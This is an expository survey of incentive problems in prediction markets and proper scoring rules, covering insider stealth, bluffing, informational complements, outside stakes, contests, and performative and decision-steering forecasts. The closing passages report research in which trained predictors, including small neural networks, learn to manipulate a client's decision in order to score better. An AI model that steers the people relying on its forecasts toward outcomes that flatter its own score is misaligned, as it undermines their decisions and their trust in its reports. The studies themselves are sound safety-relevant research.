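Much trading on inside information is illegal, so the risk of prosecution gives an insider another reason to avoid notice. *Wealth or Stealth?* (2025) adds legal risk to a Kyle-type model with a large crowd of noise traders, in which the insider chooses how large his trades should be relative to the crowd. Fitted to data on insider trading volumes, the model indicates moderate stealth and markedly less informative prices. In a simplified model in *On Information Controls* (Gu and Zhang, 2026), an insider whose trading pattern could give him away may act on only part of what he knows.

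Qiao and Xia (2026), in *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk*, model an investigation that runs while the insider trades. Heavier trading makes prosecution more likely at each moment, and prosecution bars him from the market and makes the asset's value public. His trading may intensify without limit near the end, when little time remains to catch him. Higher penalties don't make up for less diligent surveillance. Civil penalties based on profit leave the insider many equally good ways to spread his trades over time, while criminal penalties based on the trades themselves leave only one best way.

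### Costly delay and costly exposure

These models suggest that an insider conceals information for less time when waiting reduces his profit, as it does when a rival has the same information or the information will soon be stale. When being observed reduces his profit, he mainly changes how he conceals what he knows, by trading randomly, making smaller trades or waiting for someone else to move.

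A disclosure rule can make it less risky for an insider to delay trading, as well as more costly for him to reveal what he knows. Cao and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Zhang that disclosure can make prices less informative when the insider dislikes risk. Disclosing his trades removes the noise traders' lasting effect on the price, so later prices are less uncertain and he has less reason to trade quickly.

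If the market at the company in the earlier example worked like Kyle's, showing the test result to a second engineer would help more than publishing the first engineer's trades. With three rounds of trading, adding the second engineer would cut the variance remaining after the first round from 78% to 48%, while publication would cut it only to 67%. But the second engineer would have to see the same test result, because if the two had different evidence, both might have a reason to wait.

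## Does a market built from scoring rules make traders honest?

A market scoring rule makes it harder for traders to hide their beliefs than Kyle's market does, because it has no noise traders and everyone sees each new forecast. An engineer who moves the probability only once does best to move it to her own belief.

A trader who has moved before also reports honestly on her last move, because she then faces an ordinary proper scoring rule. As Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on bluffing, her earlier payments no longer depend on anything she does, and she can't change the forecast she is about to replace.

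Earlier moves are harder to analyse. The simplest example is a market with two traders and three moves, in which Alice moves, then Bob, then Alice again. Bob has only one move, so he posts what he believes after seeing Alice's forecast. Alice's last move is honest too. Her first move is harder to analyse because what Bob learns from it affects the price at which she starts her last move.

Results for this small market carry over to bigger ones, because one can treat several people who trade between two of Alice's moves as a single Bob who holds all their evidence. In the models, traders are risk-neutral and know the order of play and how everyone's evidence relates to the outcome, but not what the others have seen.

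### Evidence with a common cause

*Gaming Prediction Markets*, by Chen and colleagues, gives an example in which Alice has no reason to hide anything. A market forecasts whether a factory used good or poor materials for a batch of products. A product breaks in its first month with probability 1% if the materials were good and 10% if they were poor, and each customer knows only whether their own has broken. One breakage makes another more likely only because it is evidence of poor materials. The customers' signals are therefore independent given the outcome, meaning that once the quality of the materials is known, learning that one product broke doesn't change the probability that another did.

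In this case, honest reporting by every trader at the first opportunity is an equilibrium under the log rule. The paper on bluffing proved this for a finite number of moves. *Gaming Prediction Markets* shows that no other equilibrium exists and extends the result to markets with unlimited moves.

The proof compares what Alice earns if she corrects a false forecast r before Bob moves with what she earns if she waits until after. Posting r costs her the same in both cases, and if she corrects it before Bob moves, she earns exactly as much in total as she would by being honest. Lying is therefore more profitable than honesty only if she gains by letting Bob move before she corrects the forecast.

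With the log rule and signals that are independent given the outcome, Alice loses by reporting a false belief r. Her loss equals the relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between her probabilities for Bob's signal and those of someone who really believed r. Relative entropy is never negative, and here it is zero only if r is Alice's true belief.

### Two coins

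Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the market forecasts whether both landed heads. The price starts at 0.25. Under the log rule, moving the price from old to new pays ln(new/old) if both coins landed heads and ln((1 − new)/(1 − old)) otherwise.

If Alice has tails, she knows the answer is no. She earns ln(1/0.75), or 0.288, by honestly moving the price from 0.25 to 0. If she pretends to have heads, she moves the price up to 0.5 and loses 0.405 on that trade. But if Bob trusts her and has heads himself, he'll conclude that both coins are heads and move the price to 1. Alice then moves it to 0 and earns an infinite amount, because the forecast she replaces has a log score of minus infinity. Honest first moves therefore can't be an equilibrium, because if Bob trusted them, lying would be more profitable for Alice.

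Bob should therefore discount a price of 0.5. To work out by how much, the paper on bluffing limits Alice to two first-round policies. She can be honest, or she can act as if she had heads whatever her coin shows. In the equilibrium of this restricted game, she is honest with probability 2/3 and follows the second policy with probability 1/3. She has heads and posts 0.5 half the time, and has tails and posts 0.5 one-sixth of the time (1/2 × 1/3), so she has heads in three-quarters of the cases where she posts 0.5. Bob then moves the price to 3/4, not 1, if he has heads, and to 0 if he has tails.

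Correcting Bob now earns Alice a finite amount. If she has tails and he has moved to 3/4, taking the price down to 0 pays ln(1/0.25), or 1.386. This happens half the time, so the correction is worth 0.693 on average. After the initial loss of 0.405, Alice earns 0.288 from bluffing, the same as she would have earned by being honest. She would always bluff with tails if Bob moved higher than 3/4, and never if he stopped lower.

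This equilibrium depends heavily on the restriction. Suppose Alice may also leave the price at 0.25, and Bob, holding heads, would respond by moving it to x. Her last move then earns ln(1/x) if she has heads and ln(1/(1 − x)) if she has tails, but only in the half of cases where Bob has heads. For any x, at least one of these amounts is ln 2 or more, so for at least one result of her toss, leaving the price alone earns her an average of 0.347 or more. The restricted equilibrium gives her only 0.288 with either result.

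Silence is an equilibrium once Alice can choose any price. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), Gao, Zhang and Chen give a general formula for how Bob might respond to unexpected prices. Under that formula, if Bob holds heads in this example, he answers a price of r by moving to 3r/(1 + 2r). Alice's expected profit is then ½ ln(16(1 − r)(1 + 2r)/9) whichever way her coin landed, and it is highest when she leaves the price at 0.25. The two-coin example is therefore good evidence that Alice won't be honest at first, but weaker evidence that she will bluff.

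Gao and colleagues also prove that Alice's only equilibrium first move is to leave the price at its starting probability if the traders' signals are independent of each other before anyone knows the outcome and each signal always makes some difference to the forecast. The two coins meet the first condition but not the second, since Bob's coin is irrelevant once Alice has tails. In that example, the formula shows that silence is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

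With more traders, the delay can last almost until the market closes. In every equilibrium that Gao and colleagues find, each trader except the first to finish stays silent until the trader whose final move comes just before theirs has made it. If three people have ten turns each, there is an equilibrium in which the first nine rounds reveal nothing.

### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain why the customers hurry and the coin-tossers wait. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain depends on how close together they are, and you can't learn much about that from either one alone.

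To see why this matters, consider how Alice and Bob share the sponsor's money. Their profits add up to the score of the final forecast minus the score of the first. In the two-coin example the final forecast is always correct, since Alice can tell Bob's coin from his move whenever it matters to her. The expected total is therefore 0.562, whatever she does first. Here is how they divide it if Bob knows which policy she is following:

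| Alice's first-round policy | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Honest with probability 2/3, otherwise acts as if heads | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Silent | 0.347 | 0.216 |

Alice can increase her own share only by reducing Bob's. Bob earns whatever his coin adds to the information she has already released. His coin adds more once hers is known, so she conceals hers. If their evidence were substitutes, she would do best to reveal everything immediately, because that would leave Bob the least to add.

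Chen and Waggoner turn this into a definition. Let V(A) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who has seen evidence A. Then A and B are substitutes if, for any less informative version A′ of A,

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A).

For complements, the inequality runs the other way. The definition is "strong" if it covers every A′ that can be produced from A, including versions with random noise added. The strong version is the one that matters for markets, because Alice can reveal only part of what she knows, or a noisy version of it. Suppose a question has two halves. Two traders know the same fact about the first half, and each holds one of two clues to the second half that are useless apart. Their combined evidence may count as substitutes, but each trader would still want to withhold their clue. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction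 Markets*, mention a stranger case from their earlier work, in which a trader with a single bit of information wants to release part of it immediately and part of it at the end.

Chen and Waggoner's first theorem applies when traders' signals are strong substitutes, with the inequality strict, and traders can work out one another's signals from honest forecasts. In every equilibrium, for any set of traders and any trading order, each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn. The last newcomer may wait until the close, since nobody else has anything left to add. A trader who waited to reveal her evidence would earn only what it added to everyone else's evidence by then. It would add more now, so she does better to reveal it and stop trading.

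By their second theorem, strict strong complements make traders delay in every equilibrium. Each trader reveals nothing until the trader who finishes before them has made a final move. These are perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which traders must also respond sensibly to moves they didn't expect. Without this requirement, traders might deter one another from waiting by threatening to act against their own interests.

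Both theorems have converses. If the signals aren't strong substitutes, there is some trading order in which no perfect Bayesian equilibrium has traders reveal everything immediately. If the signals aren't strong complements, there is some group of traders and some trading order in which no such equilibrium has everyone delay. A sponsor who wants to guarantee prompt honesty in every trading order therefore needs signals that are strong substitutes.

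Gao and colleagues examine some of the many cases in between. They study the three-move market when signals are dependent both before and after one knows the outcome, and Alice's signal takes only two values. They show that if an equilibrium exists, her first move must follow one of three patterns. She may be honest, she may be silent, or she may always post the same forecast with one signal and, with the other, sometimes post that forecast and sometimes the truth. The last pattern resembles the bluff with the coins. They also give an example of such signals for which honesty is an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues give a simpler example in their paper on bluffing. If Bob has an even chance of seeing Alice's coin and otherwise sees nothing, Alice gains nothing by delaying, so she reports at once.

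The same theory applies to some contests, such as a machine-learning competition that Chen and Waggoner discuss. Entrants take turns improving a shared model, and each earns a reward equal to the resulting reduction in the model's error on test data. Entrants whose knowledge overlaps should submit early, while those whose knowledge is useful only in combination should hold back. Chen and Waggoner leave open which kind of knowledge entrants with separate data sets usually have.

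### The choice of scoring rule

Whether pieces of evidence are substitutes depends on which scoring rule the sponsor uses. The Brier score and the log score both make a single forecaster honest, but they can lead to different behaviour in a market.

Suppose an on-time launch has a prior probability of 0.9, and two engineers each run a test that points to the right outcome 80% of the time. The tests err independently. One bad result lowers the probability to 0.69, and two lower it to 0.36. The expected improvement in the score from each test is:

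| Scoring rule | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Brier | 0.015 | 0.019 |

The log rule pays more for the first test, whereas the Brier rule pays more for the second. An engineer in a Brier market would therefore rather go second, even though the tests are independent given the outcome. Chen and Waggoner use this case to show that the favourable result for such signals, which holds generally under the log rule, fails under the quadratic (Brier) rule.

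Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, finds that when evidence follows a normal distribution and forecasts are repeated, a market that uses the Brier score never makes traders truthful. A market that uses the log score does, provided the traders' signals aren't too closely correlated, positively or negatively.

A sponsor could try to design a better rule. Evidence is worth more where the convex curve behind the rule bends more sharply, so a curve that bends more sharply near the starting forecast than further out pays more for the first piece of evidence than for later ones. This encourages traders to come forward early.

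For some questions, though, no curve works. Suppose the event is that two fair bits, one held by Alice and one by Bob, differ. Either bit alone leaves the probability at 1/2, so under any proper scoring rule, whichever bit is revealed second earns the pair's entire reward. Chen and Waggoner show that the bits remain complements under every rule even if each is 1 with some other probability between 25% and 75%. They also prove that no signals are substitutes under every rule, except in trivial cases where each trader's signal alone leads to the same forecast as all the signals together.

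### Does the information come out eventually?

In a market with a fixed number of moves, even traders who delay must eventually make a last move, but no one has to if trading can continue indefinitely. Dimitrov and Sami studied the indefinite case for independent signals and the log rule, in work that *Gaming Prediction Markets* incorporates. They found no equilibrium that reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades.

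But the price can still converge to the value that traders would calculate if they pooled their information. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) showed that this happens in every equilibrium for a large class of contracts, which he calls separable, whether the traders' signals are substitutes, complements or neither. He studied markets with infinitely many trading rounds within a limited time, both in a market scoring rule and in a model based on Kyle's.

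*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) defines a contract as non-separable if, for some prior beliefs, every trader expects it to be worth the same amount whatever they privately know, even though its value is uncertain. This can't happen with a separable contract, so as long as the value is uncertain, there is some chance that a trader will disagree with the price and can profit from moving it.

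The contract on two heads is separable because it pays in only one of the four possible results. A contract that pays if two fair bits differ is not separable, and Kong and Schoenebeck use it as an example of false consensus. Alice and Bob each see one bit and honestly announce a probability of 1/2. They agree at once and could go on agreeing forever, although their two bits together determine the answer. Neither is hiding anything, because the honest probability is 1/2 whatever their own bit shows.

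The prior matters for this contract. If each bit is a 1 with probability 0.6, Alice's honest forecast is 0.4 when she holds a 1 and 0.6 when she holds a 0, so Bob can read her bit from the price. The sponsor can also offer a different contract, one that pays $1 for each bit that is a 1. Ostrovsky shows that contracts whose value is the sum of the traders' signals are separable, so the price would converge to $0, $1 or $2, and a price of $1 would mean that the bits differ.

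To redesign the question this way, the sponsor must know roughly which traders hold which information. According to Galanis and Mikhalishchev, only two kinds of contract are separable for every distribution of information among traders. One pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest. The other has three payoffs, with the highest and the lowest each paid in just one state. They also find that if traders can buy signals at a low enough cost, any contract that pays a different amount in every state will aggregate information. A few contracts may fail at any cost above zero. The contract on differing bits has payoffs of this kind, since it pays the same in two states and less in two others.

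Ostrovsky's result also assumes that traders can assign precise probabilities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts may fail to aggregate information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike the imprecision. The starting price, which should not matter in the long run, can then affect the price the market settles on.

### A market that pays from a shared pool

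The engineer with one move stopped at 0.64 in a dynamic parimutuel market, where later bets dilute the winners' share of the pool. That figure comes from the market's payout formula.

Suppose the market has *a* yes shares and one no share. In the version in Chen and colleagues' paper on bluffing, the pool contains √(*a*² + 1) dollars, up to a choice of units. The market probability of yes is *a*²/(*a*² + 1), and if yes wins, each yes share pays the pool divided by *a*. The market opens with *a* = 1, so the probability starts at 1/2 and the pool at √2.

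Alice believes yes has probability p, and expects a perfectly informed trader to follow her. If yes is true, this follower buys yes shares without limit, and the payout on each one falls towards $1, the lowest it can be. If yes is false, Alice's shares are worthless. Buying until there are a yes shares therefore brings her an expected profit of

p(a − 1) − (√(a² + 1) − √2).

The slope of this expression is p − a/√(a² + 1), which is zero when a²/(a² + 1) = p². The left-hand side is the market probability, so Alice stops buying when it reaches p². If p is below about 0.707, then p² is below the opening probability of 1/2, so she buys nothing and the market probability stays at 1/2.

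The engineer, with p = 0.8, buys a third of a share for about 25.2 cents and expects it to return 26.7 cents. If nobody followed her, she would profit most by pushing the probability to about 0.72 under Chen and colleagues' profit formula, not to 0.8 as they say, because her own purchases also reduce the payout per share. Fear of the follower therefore accounts for only about half of the gap between 0.8 and 0.64.

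### Designs that reward prompt honesty

Since traders delay to earn more later, one remedy is to pay less for later forecasts. *Gaming Prediction Markets* proposes a discounted market scoring rule, which reduces every payment by a factor that depends on when the trade took place. When trading is unlimited and signals are independent, the gap between the price and the full-information forecast then shrinks exponentially towards zero, at a rate that depends on the discount and on how complementary the signals are.

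This kind of discounting reduces the reward for bluffing but doesn't remove it. Ban proposes instead discounting each forecast's score according to when its author posted it. A trader's payment is then the difference between two scores with different discounts. Ban shows that a steep enough discount turns signals that weren't substitutes into substitutes, and makes prompt, honest reporting an equilibrium under fairly mild conditions.

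The main exception is evidence that is perfectly correlated given the outcome. The differing bits are an example, because anyone who knows the outcome and one bit can work out the other. In another example, from Ban, an expert receives a reading of some quantity on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, and the expert receives a second on Tuesday. Each reading is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability. One reading doesn't reveal the quantity, but two different readings average to it exactly. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of knowing the answer on Monday. If the expert keeps quiet, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce it on Tuesday. Under the log rule, the reward for being the first with an exact answer is unlimited, so a discount can't make it worthwhile to publish honestly on Sunday.

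Ban considers two other designs, both with serious drawbacks. One pays every trader the score of the final forecast, so they all want it to be accurate and have no reason to mislead each other. But they also have no reason to hurry, and people who know nothing can join and collect the same payment. The other calculates a payment for each of a trader's forecasts and gives her only the lowest. A second forecast can then only reduce her expected pay, so she makes one honest forecast when it suits her best and keeps anything she learns afterwards private.

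Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, aim for a stronger guarantee. In the equilibria discussed so far, a trader is honest because she expects the others to be. Ghoneim and Williamson call a market strategy-proof if honesty is a trader's best policy even when others are manipulating it. They find that an ordinary scoring-rule market makes traders truthful only under three conditions:

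- Traders report in an order fixed in advance.
- Each trader reports once, and can influence the others only through that report.
- Each trader expects that taking others' views into account won't lower her own pay.

Few real markets meet all three. Ghoneim and Williamson design markets that work without them. In their model, each trader combines a private opinion with a fixed impression of what others think, using a set rule, and honesty means promptly reporting the combined belief. Ban models traders who reason about each other's strategies, and argues that honesty can't be the best policy against every opponent. A trader who knows that someone else has distorted the price should correct for it, so her best forecast depends on what the others are doing.

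Stronger guarantees also cost the sponsor more. In an ordinary Brier market that starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 0.25, even if 50 employees take part. The sponsor could stop employees' pay from depending on each other's forecasts by scoring each employee separately against the starting probability. It could then owe each of them 0.25, or 12.5 in total, and would have to collect the forecasts privately so that nobody could wait and copy. Ghoneim and Williamson, whose markets also make extra payments to traders, calculate how much dropping each of the three conditions adds to the worst-case loss. They prove that no market can drop the conditions with a smaller increase.

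## When does a proper scoring rule fail to elicit the belief?

Scoring each employee separately and in private removes any reason to hide a belief from colleagues. But the proof that a proper rule rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and has no influence on the event. An adviser who owns shares in the company being forecast also cares about its share price, and a forecaster whose client acts on the forecast may influence the event.

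### A stake in the published number

Suppose the engineer pays the Brier penalty out of a fixed fee, and also gains k times whatever probability she reports. If she believes p and reports q, her expected pay, apart from the fee, is

kq − (q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is k − 2(q − p), which is zero at

q = p + k/2.

With k = 0.2, the engineer reports ten percentage points more than she believes, so if she believes 0.8 she reports 0.9. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by 0.01 but gains her 0.02 from the stake. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so even a tiny stake leads to some exaggeration unless her belief is already 1.

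An adviser with a financial stake in the event it forecasts can face this incentive. Say a bank pays an analyst $1,000, minus $1,000 times the Brier loss, for a public forecast of whether a merger will go through. The analyst owns 200 contracts that pay $1 each if the merger goes through, and can sell them at whatever probability the forecast gives. Each percentage point added to the forecast adds $2 to the proceeds, so k is 200/1,000, or 0.2. An analyst who believes 0.8 publishes 0.9, losing $10 of the expected fee but collecting $20 more from the sale. With 1,000 contracts, any analyst who thought the merger at least 50% likely would publish a probability of 1.

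If the analyst had to keep the contracts until the merger was settled, the distortion would disappear, because the contracts would then pay the same whatever the forecast had been. Chen, Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction for risk-neutral traders in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. Their example is a vaccine maker that trades in a market the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. The company earns more in a bad flu season whatever it reports, so that income gives it no reason to lie. But it also earns more when the forecast is high, which gives it a reason to report a worse flu season than it expects.

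In their model, the company trades first and one other trader follows. If everyone knows about the stake, the company's trade can still reveal its information. A company with evidence of a bad season makes a trade so costly that a company with evidence of a mild one wouldn't copy it. If the other trader is unsure whether the stake exists, and the stake is large enough, no trade is convincing and some information stays hidden.

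A client who knows k can recover the belief by subtracting k/2 from the report, except near 1, where the analyst has no room to exaggerate. If the client knows only that k lies between 0 and 0.2, a report of 0.9 could reflect any belief from 0.8 to 0.9. Raising the penalty to $10,000 times the Brier loss would reduce the shift from ten percentage points to one.

A proper scoring rule can fail when the forecaster has a stake in a decision that depends on the forecast. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback from the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.5 and the kickback is worth 0.04 on the scale of the Brier score. If the forecaster believes the probability of rain is p, reporting just over 0.5 worsens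 their expected score by about (0.5 − p)². The kickback outweighs this loss for any belief between 0.3 and 0.5, so forecasters with those beliefs exaggerate the chance of rain. Forecasters with other beliefs report honestly.

Boutilier fixes this by deducting from the forecaster's pay whatever she gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels her gain, leaving an ordinary proper score, and Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold beforehand. But a forecaster who expects a large deduction may refuse to take part unless the mayor pays more.

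The mayor must also know how much to deduct. If she knows each possible gain only to within δ, Boutilier shows that a forecaster may still gain up to 2δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, an error of e lowers the forecaster's expected reward by e², so a δ of 0.01 could make it worthwhile to misreport by up to √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. The incentive to misreport is greatest near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so the resulting wrong decisions do her little harm.

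In *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who wants the price as high as possible and doesn't care about losses in the market. No score can deter such a trader. They propose limiting how far a single trade can move the price.

### A prize for the best score

Many forecasting contests rank entrants by a proper score and reward only those at the top. An entrant then wants the best chance of finishing first, which can mean submitting a forecast she believes is worse. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so her chance of winning rises to 80% by her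 own estimate.

In 2007, Lichtendahl and Winkler studied two forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating each other, and found that they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Real contestants have also chosen their entries strategically. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball contest run by the data-science site Kaggle, modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize".

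Distorting forecasts to place well in a tournament helps most when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament with 30 other entrants, using the scoring rule of the forecasting site Metaculus. An entrant who knew the true probability distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them and 17.3% of the time by distorting two of the five. Beyond about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

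Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible beliefs, so some false report must do as well as the truth. They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is

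1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score runs from 0 to 1, for example 1 minus the Brier loss. The chances always add up to 1. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports it and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95.

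Under the lottery, entrants do best by reporting their true beliefs, whatever the others report and whatever their own attitude to risk. More accurate entrants also have a better chance of winning. For a single event with two entrants, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest reporting favours the better forecaster more strongly.

But luck still plays a very large part. With n forecasters and a single event, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. The reward for honesty is also weak, since misreporting a belief by ten percentage points there lowers the chance of winning by only 0.01 percentage points.

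To pick out the best forecaster more reliably, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and forecasters believe they are, honesty remains optimal and the most accurate entrant becomes almost certain to win the prize as the number of events grows. This can take many events. If one of two forecasters has an expected Brier loss of 0.18 and the other 0.20, the better one wins each lottery with probability 0.51 and needs nearly 7,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. A contest of this kind can't use the log score, because log losses are unbounded and the chance of winning a lottery must stay between 0 and 1.

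### Forecasters who dislike risk

A score that depends on the outcome is a gamble for the forecaster. An engineer believes a launch has a 0.8 chance of being on time and will receive 1 minus the Brier loss. Reporting 0.8 earns 0.96 if the launch is on time and 0.36 if it is late. Reporting 0.7 earns 0.91 or 0.51, which is slightly less on average but safer, so an engineer who dislikes risk may shade the report towards 0.5. If the engineer has no other money and values each amount by its square root, the best report is about 0.74.

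Healy describes several remedies in *ExpEcon Methods*. An experimenter can keep the payments small, so that risk hardly matters, or measure each person's attitude to risk and correct for it. The experimenter can also pay in lottery tickets, as Hossain and Okui do in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The forecaster wins either a larger or a smaller fixed prize, and her score sets her chance of winning the larger one. Because only two amounts are possible, a person who prefers more money to less wants the highest chance of the larger prize, however much she dislikes risk.

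Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this scheme on students with an $8 prize. They told them the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it. A participant who was told 0.8 had an 84% chance of winning the prize if they reported 0.8, and an 83% chance if they reported 0.7.

When participants could see how each report affected their chances, many gave false answers, mostly too close to 0.5. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports an error rate above 40%, with only 15% of participants consistently truthful. Participants who had no information about the numerical incentives made fewer errors and showed no systematic bias towards 0.5. Everyone had been told the correct probability, so ignorance of it can't explain the difference.

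A false report often seemed to protect against the unlikely outcome at little loss. Someone who believes 0.99 but reports 0.89 raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2% to 21%, and lowers it in the likely case by only about one percentage point. The overall chance of winning also falls by about one point. A calculator that combined the two cases into a single chance of winning removed the bias towards the centre, though errors remained common.

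Healy recommends a list of choices instead. Each of 100 rows offers either $8 if the event happens or $8 with a stated chance, rising from 1% to 100%, and the experimenter pays out one row at random. Someone who believes the event has an 80% chance should bet on the event up to about row 80 and take the stated chance after that. Lying would give them the less attractive option in some rows. The list doesn't require anyone to average chances across outcomes. However, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* reports a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

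### Forecasts that change the outcome

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that when John McCarthy described proper scoring in 1956, he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. A forecast that influences what it predicts is called performative. For example, a published forecast of a bank run may lead customers to withdraw their money.

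Suppose a confident launch forecast encourages the engineer's team. If she publishes 0.8, the true chance of an on-time launch is 0.8, but each ten points she adds to the forecast raise that chance by two points. Her expected Brier loss is still (q − p)² + p(1 − p), but the chance p now depends on her report q. At 0.8 the loss is 0.16. If she publishes 0.9, the chance rises to 0.82 and the loss is 0.08² + 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.154. Her best report is 0.9, because she accepts some inaccuracy in return for a more predictable launch. If ten extra points raised the chance by five or more, her best report would be 1.

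Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's belief after publication, as 0.8 does here. They prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. In about 950 situations they generated at random, each with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it brought about.

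Even an honest forecaster may face an undesirable choice among forecasts. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so a forecaster who reported only fixed points would be indifferent between making a run 10% likely and making it 90% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no events, choosing a different proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but such a rule makes accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. No rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules for yes-or-no events that remove the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

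Another approach is to adjust the forecast repeatedly, each time treating the latest true probability as fixed. If the engineer starts with a forecast of 0.5, the true chance is 0.74. Moving the forecast to 0.74 raises the chance to 0.788, the next adjustment raises it to 0.798, and the sequence converges to 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training a model this way leads to fixed points under suitable conditions. If there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the model reaches, so the model isn't choosing among them to improve its score.

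### Forecasts that select a decision

A forecast often affects the outcome only through the action someone takes in response. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is accurate, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the patient without that care and at 90% risk. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the extra care. Its expected Brier loss is 0.13, while any higher forecast has an expected loss of at least 0.41.

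The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. An accurate pair then exists: 20% with extra care and 90% without. If the forecaster reports it, the patient gets the care and her expected loss is 0.16. But if she claims that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds it and her expected loss falls to 0.09, because the outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk than at a 20% risk. Nobody ever tests the false forecast, since no patient of this type gets the care.

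Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with one forecaster, if the client always takes the action that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for a wider range of ways in which forecasts can influence actions. They also discuss three ways round the problem:

- **Pay for results.** If the forecaster earns more when patients survive, she wants the hospital to choose the right treatment. Her exact probabilities may still be wrong, so the hospital adds a proper score small enough never to outweigh the difference between treatments. It must be able to put a value on every outcome.
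- **Remove the reward for predictability.** The forecaster gains by reducing p(1 − p), the part of the Brier loss that reflects uncertainty in the outcome. With at least two similar cases for each action taken, the hospital can estimate this part and subtract it. She then has no reason to steer the decision, but no reason to be accurate about an untried treatment either.
- **Randomise.** If every action has some chance of being taken, the hospital can give more weight to the scores of the rarer ones. It would sometimes have to withhold care from patients who need it.

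Hudson's solution is to pay each of several predictors its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If two predictors both know the true risks and report them, each earns nothing whichever treatment the hospital chooses. Steering the hospital towards the more predictable option would improve both scores equally, so neither would gain.

For zero-sum scoring of two predictors to work, the hospital should judge each treatment by the more favourable of their forecasts. If one predictor falsely claims that extra care is dangerous, the other's honest forecast of 20% still leads the hospital to provide it, and the liar loses because its forecast is less accurate. Hudson proves that the hospital picks the best action in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

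Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated client usually chose the action that looked best given the forecasts. Training adjusted each network to improve its score partly by influencing the client's choice, so the networks could learn to manipulate the client.

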